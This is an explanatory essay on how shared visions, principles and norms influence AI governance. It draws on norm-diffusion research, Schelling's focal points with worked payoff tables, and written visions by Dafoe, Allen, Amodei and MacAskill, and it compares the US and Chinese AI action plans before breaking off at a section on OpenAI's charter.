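# How shared visions and principles shape AI governance

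## How a shared vision or principle can change what governments and companies do

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions, standards and habits through which societies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of it begins when governments, companies, researchers and campaigners publish a description of the future they would like AI to bring about, or a short list of principles that parties with different interests can all accept, in the hope of influencing conduct. Most of these texts are not legally binding. Scholars of international politics, law and game theory have long asked whether and how such texts change anything, and most of the useful answers predate AI.

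Older principles have a mixed record of changing what governments do. Campaigners for women's suffrage met at Seneca Falls in the United States in 1848, and it took until 1930 for the first twenty countries to give women the vote. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Many of the same people campaigned for temperance, the principle that people should give up alcohol, but it never won over enough governments to spread in the same way. Both cases come from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), a study of how standards of conduct arise and spread between countries.

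### From a vision to an institution

A vision is a description of a future worth reaching, which people use to choose among policies and institutions. A principle is a general statement of what actors ought to do, without specifying how it applies to a given case. For example, "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" is a principle, whereas a certification scheme with named safety tests is specific enough to be a policy. A norm is a standard of behaviour that a group of actors expects its members to follow, and the group criticises or penalises those who breach it. If a company can post a principle on its website and ignore it for years without anyone minding, the principle has not become a norm.

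An institution here means a lasting body or set of rules with defined powers, such as an agency, a treaty system or a company's legal structure. Sociologists often use the word more loosely, for any settled collection of practices and rules. Soft law means written international or industry rules that are not legally binding. A voluntary commitment is a specific promise by a company or state that no law obliges it to make or keep.

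In the simplest case, people who share a vision draw principles from it, governments or industry bodies write the principles up as soft law, enough actors come to expect compliance for it to become a norm, and a treaty or an agency then formalizes the norm. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights roughly took this path. The United Nations adopted it in 1948 without binding force, and Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, cite it as a case of soft law that let states try out commitments before making them formal. The last step matters because, as Finnemore and Sikkink point out, an institution defines what counts as a violation and gives states a procedure for responding together.

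This order can vary, however. Women's suffrage spread across most of the world before any global body had written it into its rules. Institutions also influence norms. At the World Bank, for example, staff economists resisted projects aimed at poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

### Designing institutions backwards from a vision

The most direct use of a vision is as a design target. Wallach and colleagues break any piece of law, hard or soft, into a function, the mechanisms that fulfil it, and a body that runs the mechanisms. If the vision is that every government learns quickly when an AI system has caused harm somewhere else, the function is sharing information about incidents. One mechanism could be an international register of incidents, which did not exist in any comprehensive form when they wrote. The body could be the Global AI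 Observatory they propose. Working backwards from the vision also shows designers where they need legal force. Of the five components in the framework Wallach and colleagues build on, only one, a body with limited powers to promote compliance with global standards, requires a treaty.

Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance treats ideal arrangements as a separate area of study. But a vision seldom specifies a single institution, and the people who fund and staff the institution have interests that the vision did not mention. Wallach and colleagues give two examples, the Partnership on AI and the Global Partnership on AI, which took on the role of international dialogue. In their judgement, the first was largely controlled by leading AI companies and the second by the interests of the G7 countries, and neither had moved much beyond verbal support for international governance.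 A mission statement that matches a vision is therefore weak evidence that the vision shaped the institution. A feature that the founders would have had reason to leave out, such as a veto or a cap on profits, would be stronger evidence.

### A principle as a focal point

A focal point is an option that people converge on because each expects the others to pick it. The idea comes from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). The best-known example, which the American Economic Association retells, is meeting a stranger in New York without having agreed on a time or place. Many of Schelling's students chose noon, under the clock at Grand Central Station.

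Prominence and uniqueness make an option focal, and uniqueness may matter more. Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked where they would go to find a partner. The eleven people who chose the house all met, but the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

Shared principles can help governments coordinate. Suppose countries A and B must each choose a testing standard for AI models and cannot bargain over it. Both gain from choosing the same standard, but A does better under standard X and B under standard Y. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

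| | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If nothing singles out either standard, one prediction is the mixed equilibrium, in which each country chooses at random, with odds that make the other indifferent between X and Y. Let q be the probability that B adopts X. A expects 3q from adopting X and 2(1 − q) from adopting Y, which are equal when q = 2/5. By the same reasoning, A adopts X with probability 3/5. The chance of a match is (3/5 × 2/5) + (2/5 × 3/5) = 0.48, and each country expects a payoff of 1.2. Suppose instead that both have read a widely known text that recommends X, and each expects the other to follow it. A gets 3 and B gets 2. B would have preferred that both adopt Y, but 2 is better than 1.2, and either country would lose by switching to Y alone, so nobody has to enforce the recommendation.

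Schelling tried the same game on an informal sample of people, with dollars for payoffs and heads and tails for the two options. Heads was the choice of 16 of the 22 people in A's position and 15 of the 22 in B's. Pairing their answers at random would produce a match about 58% of the time, which is better than 48% but far from reliable.

Later experiments are more discouraging. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that even a tiny difference in payoffs makes a prominent label much less effective. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, asked 288 students to choose between slips of paper marked A and B. When a match would pay both players the same, the expected rate of matching was between 72% and 96%, and it was highest at the highest stakes. When a match would pay one player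 £5 and the other £6, with the letter determining who got more, the rate fell to about 50%, no better than chance, and tripling the stakes did not raise it.

This is a serious limit, because rival governments hardly ever value two standards equally. But it applies most directly to bare labels, and a published principle is more like the mediator's recommendation in another of Schelling's experiments. A loser and a finder had to divide $16 without talking, and a respected mediator told each of them that $11 and $5 would be reasonable. All fifteen participants wrote down the mediator's figures. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people coordinate better on an open recommendation, which each side knows the other has heard, than on a label such as the first letter of the alphabet.

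Schelling's variations suggest two risks for people who write principles. When he added extra facts about the two parties to a tax-sharing problem, most people switched from splitting the tax in proportion to income, which had seemed obvious before, to splitting it equally. Competing lists of AI principles may likewise make any one list a less obvious choice. The second risk is unfairness. In a game where one player managed to propose a letter before the organiser cut off communication, eight of the nine people who received the proposal accepted it, although they had no say in it. Whoever publishes principles first may similarly get the larger share of the benefits, which helps explain why governments care so much about whose text becomes the reference.

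### Agreement without shared reasons

Focal points help parties that want to coordinate but lack a signal. Often, however, the parties disagree about why anything should be done at all. They can still reach an incompletely theorised agreement, which is agreement on a rule or practice among parties who disagree about the reasons for it. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described this as the ordinary way lawyers and judges get along. When they cannot agree on an abstraction, they look for agreement on something more specific, settle the case on that basis, and explain no more than the case requires.

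Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy, where some experts are concerned with present harms such as bias and surveillance, and others with the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. The method suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. One candidate is the publication of AI research with obvious misuses. Some people worry about disinformation and criminal use, and others about the open development of advanced AI. Both groups can support a rule that researchers consider misuse before they publish, even if neither persuades the other.

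The historical evidence comes from arms control. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an early attempt to put atomic weapons under international control, failed. In the 1950s and 1960s, a community of technical and social scientists formed around a much narrower aim, which was to oppose anti-ballistic missile systems. Its members largely agreed on concrete policy goals, stayed in contact with Soviet scientists, and contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The contrast suggests that a narrow aim may help, but the two episodes also differed in many other ways. By 1972, for example, governments had a quarter of a century of experience with nuclear deterrence.

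Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements have drawbacks. Because the parties never examined their disagreement, they do not know how far their agreement extends, and a new development in AI may break it without warning. An early deal may also cut short a conversation that would have led everyone to a better policy. Vagueness is the danger most relevant to AI principles. Parties can settle on words so broad that no action follows from them. In that case, the agreement hides their dispute without producing any policy.

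Broad principles may be more useful when an institution interprets them. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, separates agreements on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. People who write constitutions rely on the abstract kind, and courts usually then apply it to particular cases. An international list of AI principles usually has no such court, so whoever applies the list decides what it means. Wallach and colleagues note that the Beijing AI Principles speak of "harmony" where similar lists speak of "human rights". This difference may cause no trouble inside one country, but it can when a company deploys its system across a border.

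### How norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle offers an explanation for why a government would adopt a standard it had no part in making, which neither coordination nor a deal between rivals explains. In this model, a few people promote a norm, it spreads after a tipping point, and actors eventually take it for granted. Different people and motives drive each stage.

Norms begin with "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about proper conduct who set out to persuade others. Henry Dunant's experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him, a Swiss banker, to help found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He also helped to promote the first Geneva Convention, under which armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade commanders who regarded captured doctors as spoils of war.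 Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and usually some states willing to take up the cause.

A norm reaches its tipping point when a critical mass of states has adopted it. Finnemore and Sikkink report that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have done so. In May 1997 about sixty states, roughly a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and by their count 124 took up the Ottawa treaty that December. It also matters which states adopt the norm. A state is critical if the goal fails without it. France and Britain both produced mines, so their support for the ban counted for more than that of a country that had never made or used any.

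After the tipping point, the norm spreads in a cascade. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so with no domestic pressure at all. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute this to governments' wish for legitimacy, conformity and esteem. A government adopts the norm because respectable states are now expected to follow it, and because citizens judge their rulers partly by what other countries say about them. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop debating the norm in public. Professional training contributes much to this, because engineers, lawyers and officials learn the standard along with their trade.

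The model has acknowledged gaps. Nobody has a theory of why norms tip when they do, and the threshold of "about a third" is a pattern drawn from past cases. Many norms never reach the tipping point. Those that do tend to be clear and specific, and they often concern equal rights, or bodily harm to vulnerable people where the act leads directly to the injury. This is one explanation of why suffrage succeeded and temperance did not. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, doubts that a norm's content explains so much, since other weapons that are just as terrible were not banned.

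The model gives no strong reason for optimism about AI. Many of the harms people worry about involve long and disputed causal chains. The critical states for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are the few whose companies build it, and even a large majority of other countries cannot make up for their absence. In *Governing AI With Intelligence* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Urs Gasser argued that competition between the great powers makes universal rules less likely, and pointed to the stalled talks on banning lethal autonomous weapons. He also observed that some AI norms forbid things, while others promote the technology through subsidies or protected trials, or narrow the information gap between companies and the public. A country may well join others in adopting norms that promote AI without adopting those that constrain it.

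### A yardstick for critics, courts and regulators

Critics can also use a public text against the company or government that signed it. They compare what it promised with what happened, and the signatory then has to change course, explain the gap or accept the damage to its reputation. Finnemore and Sikkink describe much campaigning for norms as exposing discrepancies between words and actions. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross collected and publicised violations. Research on human rights suggests that some leaders care enough about their image abroad to change policy significantly.

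Explanations can reveal a norm even when conduct stays the same. The United States stayed out of the land-mine treaty and kept mines in South Korea, but it felt obliged to explain its decision because there was a norm against using them.

Courts and regulators can act against a company for breaking its stated principles only if a law gives those principles effect. Such a law might ban misleading customers or investors, or impose a duty of reasonable care that a judge interprets in light of what the industry has said it does. The wording also matters, because critics can check whether a company kept a promise to publish test results before each release, but have no way to measure whether it kept a promise to "develop AI responsibly". Companies' lawyers therefore have more reason to recommend vague wording when someone is more likely to hold the company to its words.

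### When a declaration is enough

If there is no penalty for breaking a shared principle, whether it can change what governments and companies do depends on what each would gain by breaking it. In the game of choosing a standard, no one gained by breaking it. Two other games show what happens as the temptation grows.

Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to run expensive safety tests before releasing a model. If both test, customers come to trust the whole market. If only one does, it pays for the tests and loses sales to the other.

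| | B tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A skips tests** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. If A thinks that B will test with probability p, A's expected value is 4p from testing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from skipping. Testing is therefore at least as good as skipping once p reaches 2/3. If p is 1/2, A expects 2 from testing and 2.5 from skipping, so A skips. If B reasons the same way, both get 2 when they could have had 4. A joint declaration can reverse this choice without changing what either company wants. If it raises each company's confidence that the other will test from 1/2 to 3/4, the expected value of testing becomes 3 and that of skipping 2.75.

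However, the declaration has to be credible, and the table shows why that is hard. A company that intends to skip its tests still gains if its rival believes it will run them, because it then earns 3 instead of 2. An insincere company would therefore sign as readily as a sincere one. Visible steps that only a company planning to test would take, such as hiring testers or letting outsiders in, raise p more than a second declaration would.

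In a race the temptation is stronger. Each company now chooses between holding back a dangerous model and rushing it out.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, have promised each other not to race. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get by holding back. Trust does not help, because even a company that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing. Only a penalty for breaking the promise changes the outcome, and it has to be greater than 1 and apply to both companies. If it applies only to A, then A holds back, B races, and A gets 0.

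A penalty deters companies only if they expect to face it. If the penalty for a breach is 3 but only one breach in four is discovered, the expected penalty is 0.75, which is less than the gain of 1 from racing. This is why promises need verification, meaning checks by someone other than the promiser that the promise is being kept. The penalty can also come from the other company's response. If the two companies will meet again many times, and each would respond to a breach by racing from then on, the first to break the promise gains 1 today but loses 2 in every later round. Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* quotes later game theorists who credit Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether a party can make firm commitments, and the race is a clear example.

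Much of the disagreement about AI principles comes from different views of developers' incentives. People who see an assurance game, in which each developer will follow a norm if it expects the others to, think a well-drafted joint statement is valuable in itself. Those who see a race, in which each developer gains by breaking the norm whatever the others do, will ask for inspectors. These incentives can also change. If a company that breaks a norm loses customers, staff or government contracts worth more than the advantage it gains, the norm has already made the race less intense.

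### The cheap-talk objection

Sceptics argue that states adopt principles that require no sacrifice, follow them while it suits their interests, and ignore them when their interests change. On this view, the text only records what its parties already wanted. Game theorists call messages that are free to send and bind nobody "cheap talk", and the label fits much soft law. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) notes that non-binding mechanisms have no built-in penalty for non-compliance, and treats this as a strength because it attracts more participants. A sceptic can reply that a long list of signatories shows that the text required little of them. Wallach and colleagues, who favour soft law, concede that some states dismiss it as weak.

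Compliance alone cannot show whether a shared principle changes behaviour, because the principle may ask only for what its parties already do. Better behaviour among signatories than among other states does not show this either, because the states that signed may already have decided to change.

The useful evidence comes from cases where keeping to the text goes against a party's interests. If principles work as focal points, parties that preferred another standard should adopt the one in the text after its publication. If an incompletely theorised agreement sustains a practice, that practice should survive a change of government or management on one side. If a norm is cascading, states that face no domestic pressure should adopt it, and states that breach it should hide the breach or make excuses. If principles matter as a yardstick, exposure should change the conduct of actors who made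 a promise more than that of similar actors who made none. If a vision guided an institution's design, the drafts should contain provisions that reflect it and that the strongest party would have preferred to remove. The sceptic expects none of this, and expects parties to drop old promises at about the time keeping them becomes inconvenient.

The older cases do not clearly favour either side by these tests. France and Britain gave up a weapon that they produced, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that states accept only principles that require no sacrifice. The United States kept its mines and mainly had to explain why. The late adopters of women's suffrage acted without domestic pressure, but a sceptic may answer that they wanted to look respectable because it was in their interest. Finnemore and Sikkink would largely agree, since they reject the opposition between norms and rational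 self-interest and argue that campaigners work by changing what actors believe their interests to be. If they are right, the sceptic is correct that states follow their interests but wrong to conclude that principles have no influence, because a principle that has become a norm helps determine what those interests are.

Any particular text can be tested with four questions. What did it say, and was it specific enough for someone to notice a breach? Who accepted it, and did they endorse it (express support) or sign it (put their names to it as parties)? Who, other than those who made the promises, checks whether they keep them? What changed afterwards that would not have changed without it, especially once keeping to it required its parties to give something up?

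## Written visions of a good future with advanced AI

In his research agenda *AI Governance* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe divided research on the subject into three clusters. The first is about what AI can do and how quickly it is improving, and the second is about how companies, governments and publics compete over it. The third, "AI ideal governance", starts from the question of what these competitors would build together if they could cooperate well enough. It includes common values and principles, the design of institutions, and positive visions. Dafoe also listed norm building there in a set of slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*. The cluster takes up four of the agenda's roughly fifty pages, and Dafoe described it as the least developed, both in his document and in the field.

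### Why Dafoe wanted visions

Dafoe gave two reasons for the work. People who have decided what they want can steer events towards it, and rivals may cooperate more easily if they share an appealing vision. He hoped that an attractive, realistic and self-enforcing model of governance could be a "beacon" that led countries out of rivalry. The remaining problem would be which steps to take, and in what order, to get there from the present.

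The second reason depends on how much rivals care about getting more than each other. Dafoe thought the possible benefits and damage were both so large that rivals would be foolish to squabble over shares if that made safe development less likely. Suppose two countries that cooperate have a 90% chance of developing advanced AI safely, and each then receives half the benefits. If one of them races, the chance of safe development falls to 60%, but that country can expect 80% of the benefits if development is safe. If unsafe development is worth nothing to anyone, cooperating gives that country an average of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of the total benefits, and racing gives it 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so it races.

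Now suppose the benefits are so large that half of them would be worth 95% as much to the country as all of them, and 80% of them 99% as much. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86, and racing 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.59. A vision of abundance can change a government's choice if it persuades the government that a bigger share adds little. It will have less effect on a government whose main fear is that a rival with stronger AI will dominate it, because that government cares about the gap between the two shares.

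Dafoe knew that a vision leaves much undone. He listed six conditions that make states more likely to cooperate on AI. A vision can help with two of them, which are that the parties see a strong interest in a deal and agree on its content. It does little for the other four: trust between the parties, quick public checks on compliance, low risk to a party whose partner cheats, and weak incentives to cheat. He thought AI made the last three hard to meet, along with agreement on a deal's content. He was hopeful partly because China and the West had a fairly cooperative relationship compared with rivals in earlier arms races, but that judgement is much less accurate now.

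He also argued for writing some principles into institutions early, while the stakes are low. A company with a small chance of making enormous profits in twenty years gives up little by promising today to share them. It values distant money less, would hardly miss the last part of a vast fortune, and does not know whether it will make those profits at all. OpenAI's charter and the proposed Windfall Clause, a promise to share extreme profits, both rely on this reasoning.

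Dafoe's ideal also contains a conflict between safety and freedom that any detailed vision has to settle. Safety might require central control of AI development, or close surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. But a dictator or an oppressive majority could take control of a body with such powers. Dafoe therefore wanted designers to look for the arrangement that least restricts freedom, and to specify who decides what and by what voting rules.

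### From a value to a voting system

Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, uses the term "power-sharing liberalism" for the view that a just society needs real political equality and ways for everyone to help run it. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) applies this view to AI. It starts from the premise that technology should advance human flourishing, and derives from it a list of tasks for government and some specific institutions.

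Allen and colleagues' recommendations for governing AI include changing how Americans vote. They argue that people need autonomy to flourish, and that autonomy includes both protection from interference and "positive liberties", meaning a share in governing one's community. People who live under rules that AI companies make in private lack that share, so public agencies should take over much of the work of steering AI. This helps only if the agencies answer to the public, and generative AI may make elections worse by flooding them with toxic campaign material. Allen and colleagues blame party primaries and two-sided contests for rewarding attacks on opponents. They recommend non-partisan primaries and either ranked-choice voting, in which voters put the candidates in order, or approval voting, in which they mark every candidate they find acceptable. Under ranked-choice voting, candidates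 have less reason to insult a rival when they need second preferences from that rival's supporters.

The early steps follow fairly closely from the value, but the last one depends on facts about elections. Allen and colleagues say that political scientists should keep studying such reforms, and that these "or others" might discourage negative campaigning, yet in their key recommendations they simply call for adopting them. Someone could accept everything they say about autonomy and still prefer citizens' assemblies, which they also mention as a possible check on AI companies.

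Allen and colleagues' other proposals are closer to ordinary technology policy. They want an AI regulator that coordinates existing agencies and licenses laboratories whose research may produce new capabilities. They also want publicly owned computing power so that the government can test models independently. Internationally, they propose an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members would pledge not to be the first to use AI weapons against another country's civilians and critical infrastructure. They see the dispute between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction as an organisational problem, which could be addressed by having existing agencies deal with present harms and a new body watch for extinction risks. Stix and Maas instead want the two camps to agree on particular policies.

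### A future after the hard part

In his 14,000-word essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is much more specific about benefits than about institutions. According to EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* (2024), the essay covers biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Its best-known prediction, quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, is a "compressed 21st century" in which biology and medicine make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years once powerful AI exists.

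Amodei later explained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he had tried to describe a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks, to give people "something inspiring to fight for". The earlier essay is therefore a good answer to what safe AI would be good for, but it skips most of the period in which governance is hardest. Its medical predictions do not favour any one approach to governance, so a reader who wants the compressed century could support a national project, an international laboratory or light regulation of private companies.

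The part on peace and governance is the exception. Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and denying adversaries advanced chips. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. This strategy calls for export controls and alliances. The physicist Max Tegmark observed that it was gaining support in American and allied circles. A Chinese official who read the 2024 essay would have found a future in which China gains from AI only after losing the contest over it. Amodei has since called for companies and governments to slow down together, in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

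### A way station

The philosopher William MacAskill called accounts like Amodei's list of benefits "a far cry from a complete positive vision" because AI will do more than make the present world richer and healthier. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposed aiming instead for "viatopia", an intermediate state of society from which people are on course for a near-best future, even if they do not yet know what that future is. He compared a society in this state to a teenager who has not chosen a career but knows that a good education will keep options open.

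Viatopia depends on what he calls societal primary goods, by analogy with John Rawls's primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low levels of catastrophic risk, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. He adds that steering well requires that people can reflect on their values, that better arguments win over time, and that a wide range of futures remains possible.

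MacAskill also defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". That outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

If the best feasible outcome scores 100 and extinction scores 0, a society that is certain to reach a future worth 45 fails the test. A society with an 80% chance of a future worth 70 and a 20% chance of extinction passes, with an expected score of 56. A society with equal chances of the best outcome and extinction also passes, because its expected score is exactly 50. This fits badly with the low catastrophic risk on MacAskill's own list. For moral views on which value has no numerical scale, he offers another definition that avoids the problem by requiring a very high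 probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

The essay leaves the institutions for later. A summary of a podcast interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, lists the main questions as how widely power is distributed, who holds it, and when and how people should make major decisions. MacAskill compares the task to the American Constitutional Convention, which set up a process that allowed later experimentation and did not try to settle the outcome in advance.

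Nobody signed any of these three visions as a party, and nobody is responsible for checking whether governments or companies act on them. Any effect they have comes through readers who have power.

### Should anyone describe the end state?

Besides the gains from cooperation, people who favour describing a good future point out that rules against harm cover only part of what governments could do. Allen and colleagues argue that existing frameworks focus too much on risks, and they want public money for uses of AI that companies have little reason to develop, such as tools that help citizens take part in politics. A regulator whose only duty is to prevent harm has no reason to fund such uses. Allen and colleagues also assessed President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI against their three dimensions of flourishing. They judged that it began to address individual and community wellbeing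 and economic empowerment, but overlooked democratic stability.

The classic case against such visions is Karl Popper's critique of utopian social engineering in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that nobody can establish the ultimate ends of politics by scientific or purely rational methods. People who disagree about a blueprint therefore cannot settle the matter by argument, and those with power will be tempted to settle it by force. A large plan also changes so many things at once that its planners cannot tell which change went wrong. Popper preferred piecemeal engineering, which attacks the most urgent evils one at a time with reforms small enough to learn from.

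Amartya Sen made a different objection in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), that people can choose between two options without knowing the ideal one. Knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain does not help anyone compare the heights of two others, and governments can compare two AI bills without agreeing on the perfect society. The option that looks closest to the ideal is also not always the next best. Sen's example is a person who prefers red wine to white but would rather drink either than a mixture, even though the mixture is closer to red than white is. Similarly, if the ideal is for countries to share advanced models and inspect each other's laboratories, sharing the models without the inspections is closer to the ideal than doing neither, but could well be worse.

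The philosopher David Estlund has defended ideal theory against many such objections. He holds that a standard of justice can be correct even if people will never live up to it. This is a reasonable defence of ideals as truths about justice, but it does not help Sen's legislator choose between two bills.

A third worry is that whoever writes the vision will build their own values into it. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that their claim about autonomy and democracy is "problematic" for non-democratic societies. Democracies need not drop the claim for this reason, but it prevents the United States and China from coordinating on this vision.

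MacAskill designed viatopia partly to avoid these objections. He agrees with Popper that utopias have a bad record, and expects our descendants to find our utopias abhorrent too. He thinks piecemeal reform is also inadequate, because superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans in every domain) will bring many huge problems at once, and a government has to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer.

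Viatopia probably does not settle that choice. MacAskill lists both abundance and low catastrophic risk, but he gives no weights for trading one off against the other. Simon, a commenter on the essay, pointed out that piecemeal reformers would probably pursue the same goods, and asked for cases where the two approaches would lead to different actions. Another reader, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's example of the teenager partly answers this. We have far more experience of how conditions such as peace and education help people with varied goals than we have of perfect societies, though none of that experience comes from a society with superintelligence.

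The condition that better arguments should win has a similar difficulty. Wei Dai, another commenter, noted that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so someone has to judge, or everyone has to accept a method of judging. MacAskill also wants viatopian structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Popper would have objected, because people cannot easily recover from a mistaken reform if it is hard to reverse.

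Viatopia does better against Sen's criticism, because expected value provides a scale on which people can compare any two states of society, however far either is from the best. But they need to agree on the values that go into it. MacAskill allows that some people may believe that no dictator, however kind, can bring about a near-best future. They and their opponents could assign the same probabilities to a society's possible futures and still disagree about whether it is a viatopia. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a related criticism of a mathematical theory of value that MacAskill calibrated to moral intuitions he and his collaborators endorse. The critic sees this as another case of the belief Popper attacked, that a powerful intellectual method can supply answers that the people involved would otherwise have to work out for themselves.

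Even institutions that look neutral raise the problem. Simon proposed that competitive markets, with taxes on harmful side effects, might be the best route to viatopia, since they let the future emerge without anyone designing it. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that, in economic theory, markets without market failures only reach a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses, and that billions of people could still be poor at that point. Simon agreed that redistribution was important. How much to redistribute is a question about values, and people would have to answer it before they reached viatopia.

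Viatopia therefore avoids the most rigid kind of blueprint, but it shifts much of the disagreement from which future to pursue to how to choose one. This may still be progress, because rivals who cannot accept each other's goals sometimes accept the same procedure. The proposal would be more convincing with a theory of power. Mathers noticed that the essay never mentions the concentration of wealth or power, and the podcast summary raises the issue only as a question. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, objected to positive visions of the transition in general, arguing that they may make readers forget that the safest course is to delay it.

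### Two national visions in one week

Allen and colleagues compared national approaches to governing AI at the start of 2024 and found that countries mostly extended the values they already had. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required content to reflect core socialist values. Japan relied on "Society 5.0", its plan to solve problems such as an ageing population through technology, and had no law that directly restricted AI. The European Union built on individual rights, and the United States combined rights with national security and economic competitiveness.

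Governments can also replace a vision quickly. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and on 23 July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It describes a race for global dominance in AI that the United States and its allies must win, and promises the American people a new age of "human flourishing" if they do. The plan has three pillars: faster innovation with less regulation, more data centres and energy, and leadership in diplomacy and security. The third includes exporting American AI to allies, tightening controls on chips and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Allen and colleagues also use the phrase "human flourishing", but they propose a licensing regulator.

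Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, the Chinese government published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*. It presents AI as an international public good, gives the United Nations a central role, and calls for helping developing countries that lack computing power and skills. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. On paper this is the more inclusive vision, but it also serves Chinese interests. A system in which every state has a voice and respects the others' sovereignty would reduce American influence and protect China's controls at home.

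Both governments endorse open-source AI and want to test systems for dangerous capabilities, so they may be able to agree on some particular practices. But each wants other countries to adopt its own technology and standards. The two visions work more like rival proposals in the standards game, where each side gains if the other gives way, than like a shared focal point.

### How national strategies create urgency

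Most governments that publish an AI strategy write it for their own citizens and industries. In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) studied how these strategies build a sense of purpose. They collected 22 strategies from 21 countries in the European Economic Area, published between September 2017 and February 2020 and totalling 1,068 pages, and coded them by hand for recurring narratives and emotional cues. One of the researchers also sat on three drafting committees over six months, and the team interviewed three policy experts who had worked on strategies.

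The researchers found three narratives in national AI strategies. In the first, drafters associate "good AI" with values such as fairness and human control. In the second, they make AI feel familiar and national. The German government wants "AI made in Germany" to be a mark of quality, and the Czech strategy notes that the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot". In the third, which the researchers consider the most important, drafters combine hope with fear and tell particular groups how to respond. The Belgian strategy says AI could leave people more time for family and creativity, then almost immediately warns that the country is "at risk of falling behind".

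The interviews suggest that much of this was deliberate. One adviser described the aim as "something like a political mandate for action", with the details to follow in later policy. A vision used this way mainly authorises spending and laws that its drafters have yet to work out. Another adviser recalled a country whose president imposed the rhetoric.

To check their own reading, Bucher and colleagues ran software that scores each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Most sentences were neutral or positive, but negative ones recurred in most documents. Icelandic drafters put their warnings near the start, while warnings recur throughout the Belgian and Austrian texts. But the software works mainly from word lists, so it may score a neutral sentence about risk management as negative.

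The fear of falling behind is a problem for Dafoe's hope that visions will help rivals cooperate, because it gives a government a reason to act by casting other countries as competitors. Governments with very different values, in Europe and elsewhere, use similar arguments to tell their citizens why they must hurry. Bucher and colleagues cite Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that the Chinese, American, French and German strategies all describe AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, and appeal to international competition.

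It is unknown how far readers believe the story. Bucher and colleagues did not measure anyone's feelings or trace effects on behaviour, and their sample predates ChatGPT. They suggest that the texts also resemble one another because officials are harder to blame for a failed policy if they repeated what other governments had written.

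## OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity

OpenAI's founders wrote their vision into the legal purpose of a charity. Public officials can therefore enforce it, and it is harder to change than a government's AI strategy, which the government can replace whenever it likes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published the underlying idea a year earlier in *Superintelligence* (2014). He proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for everyone's benefit and in line with widely held ethical ideals.

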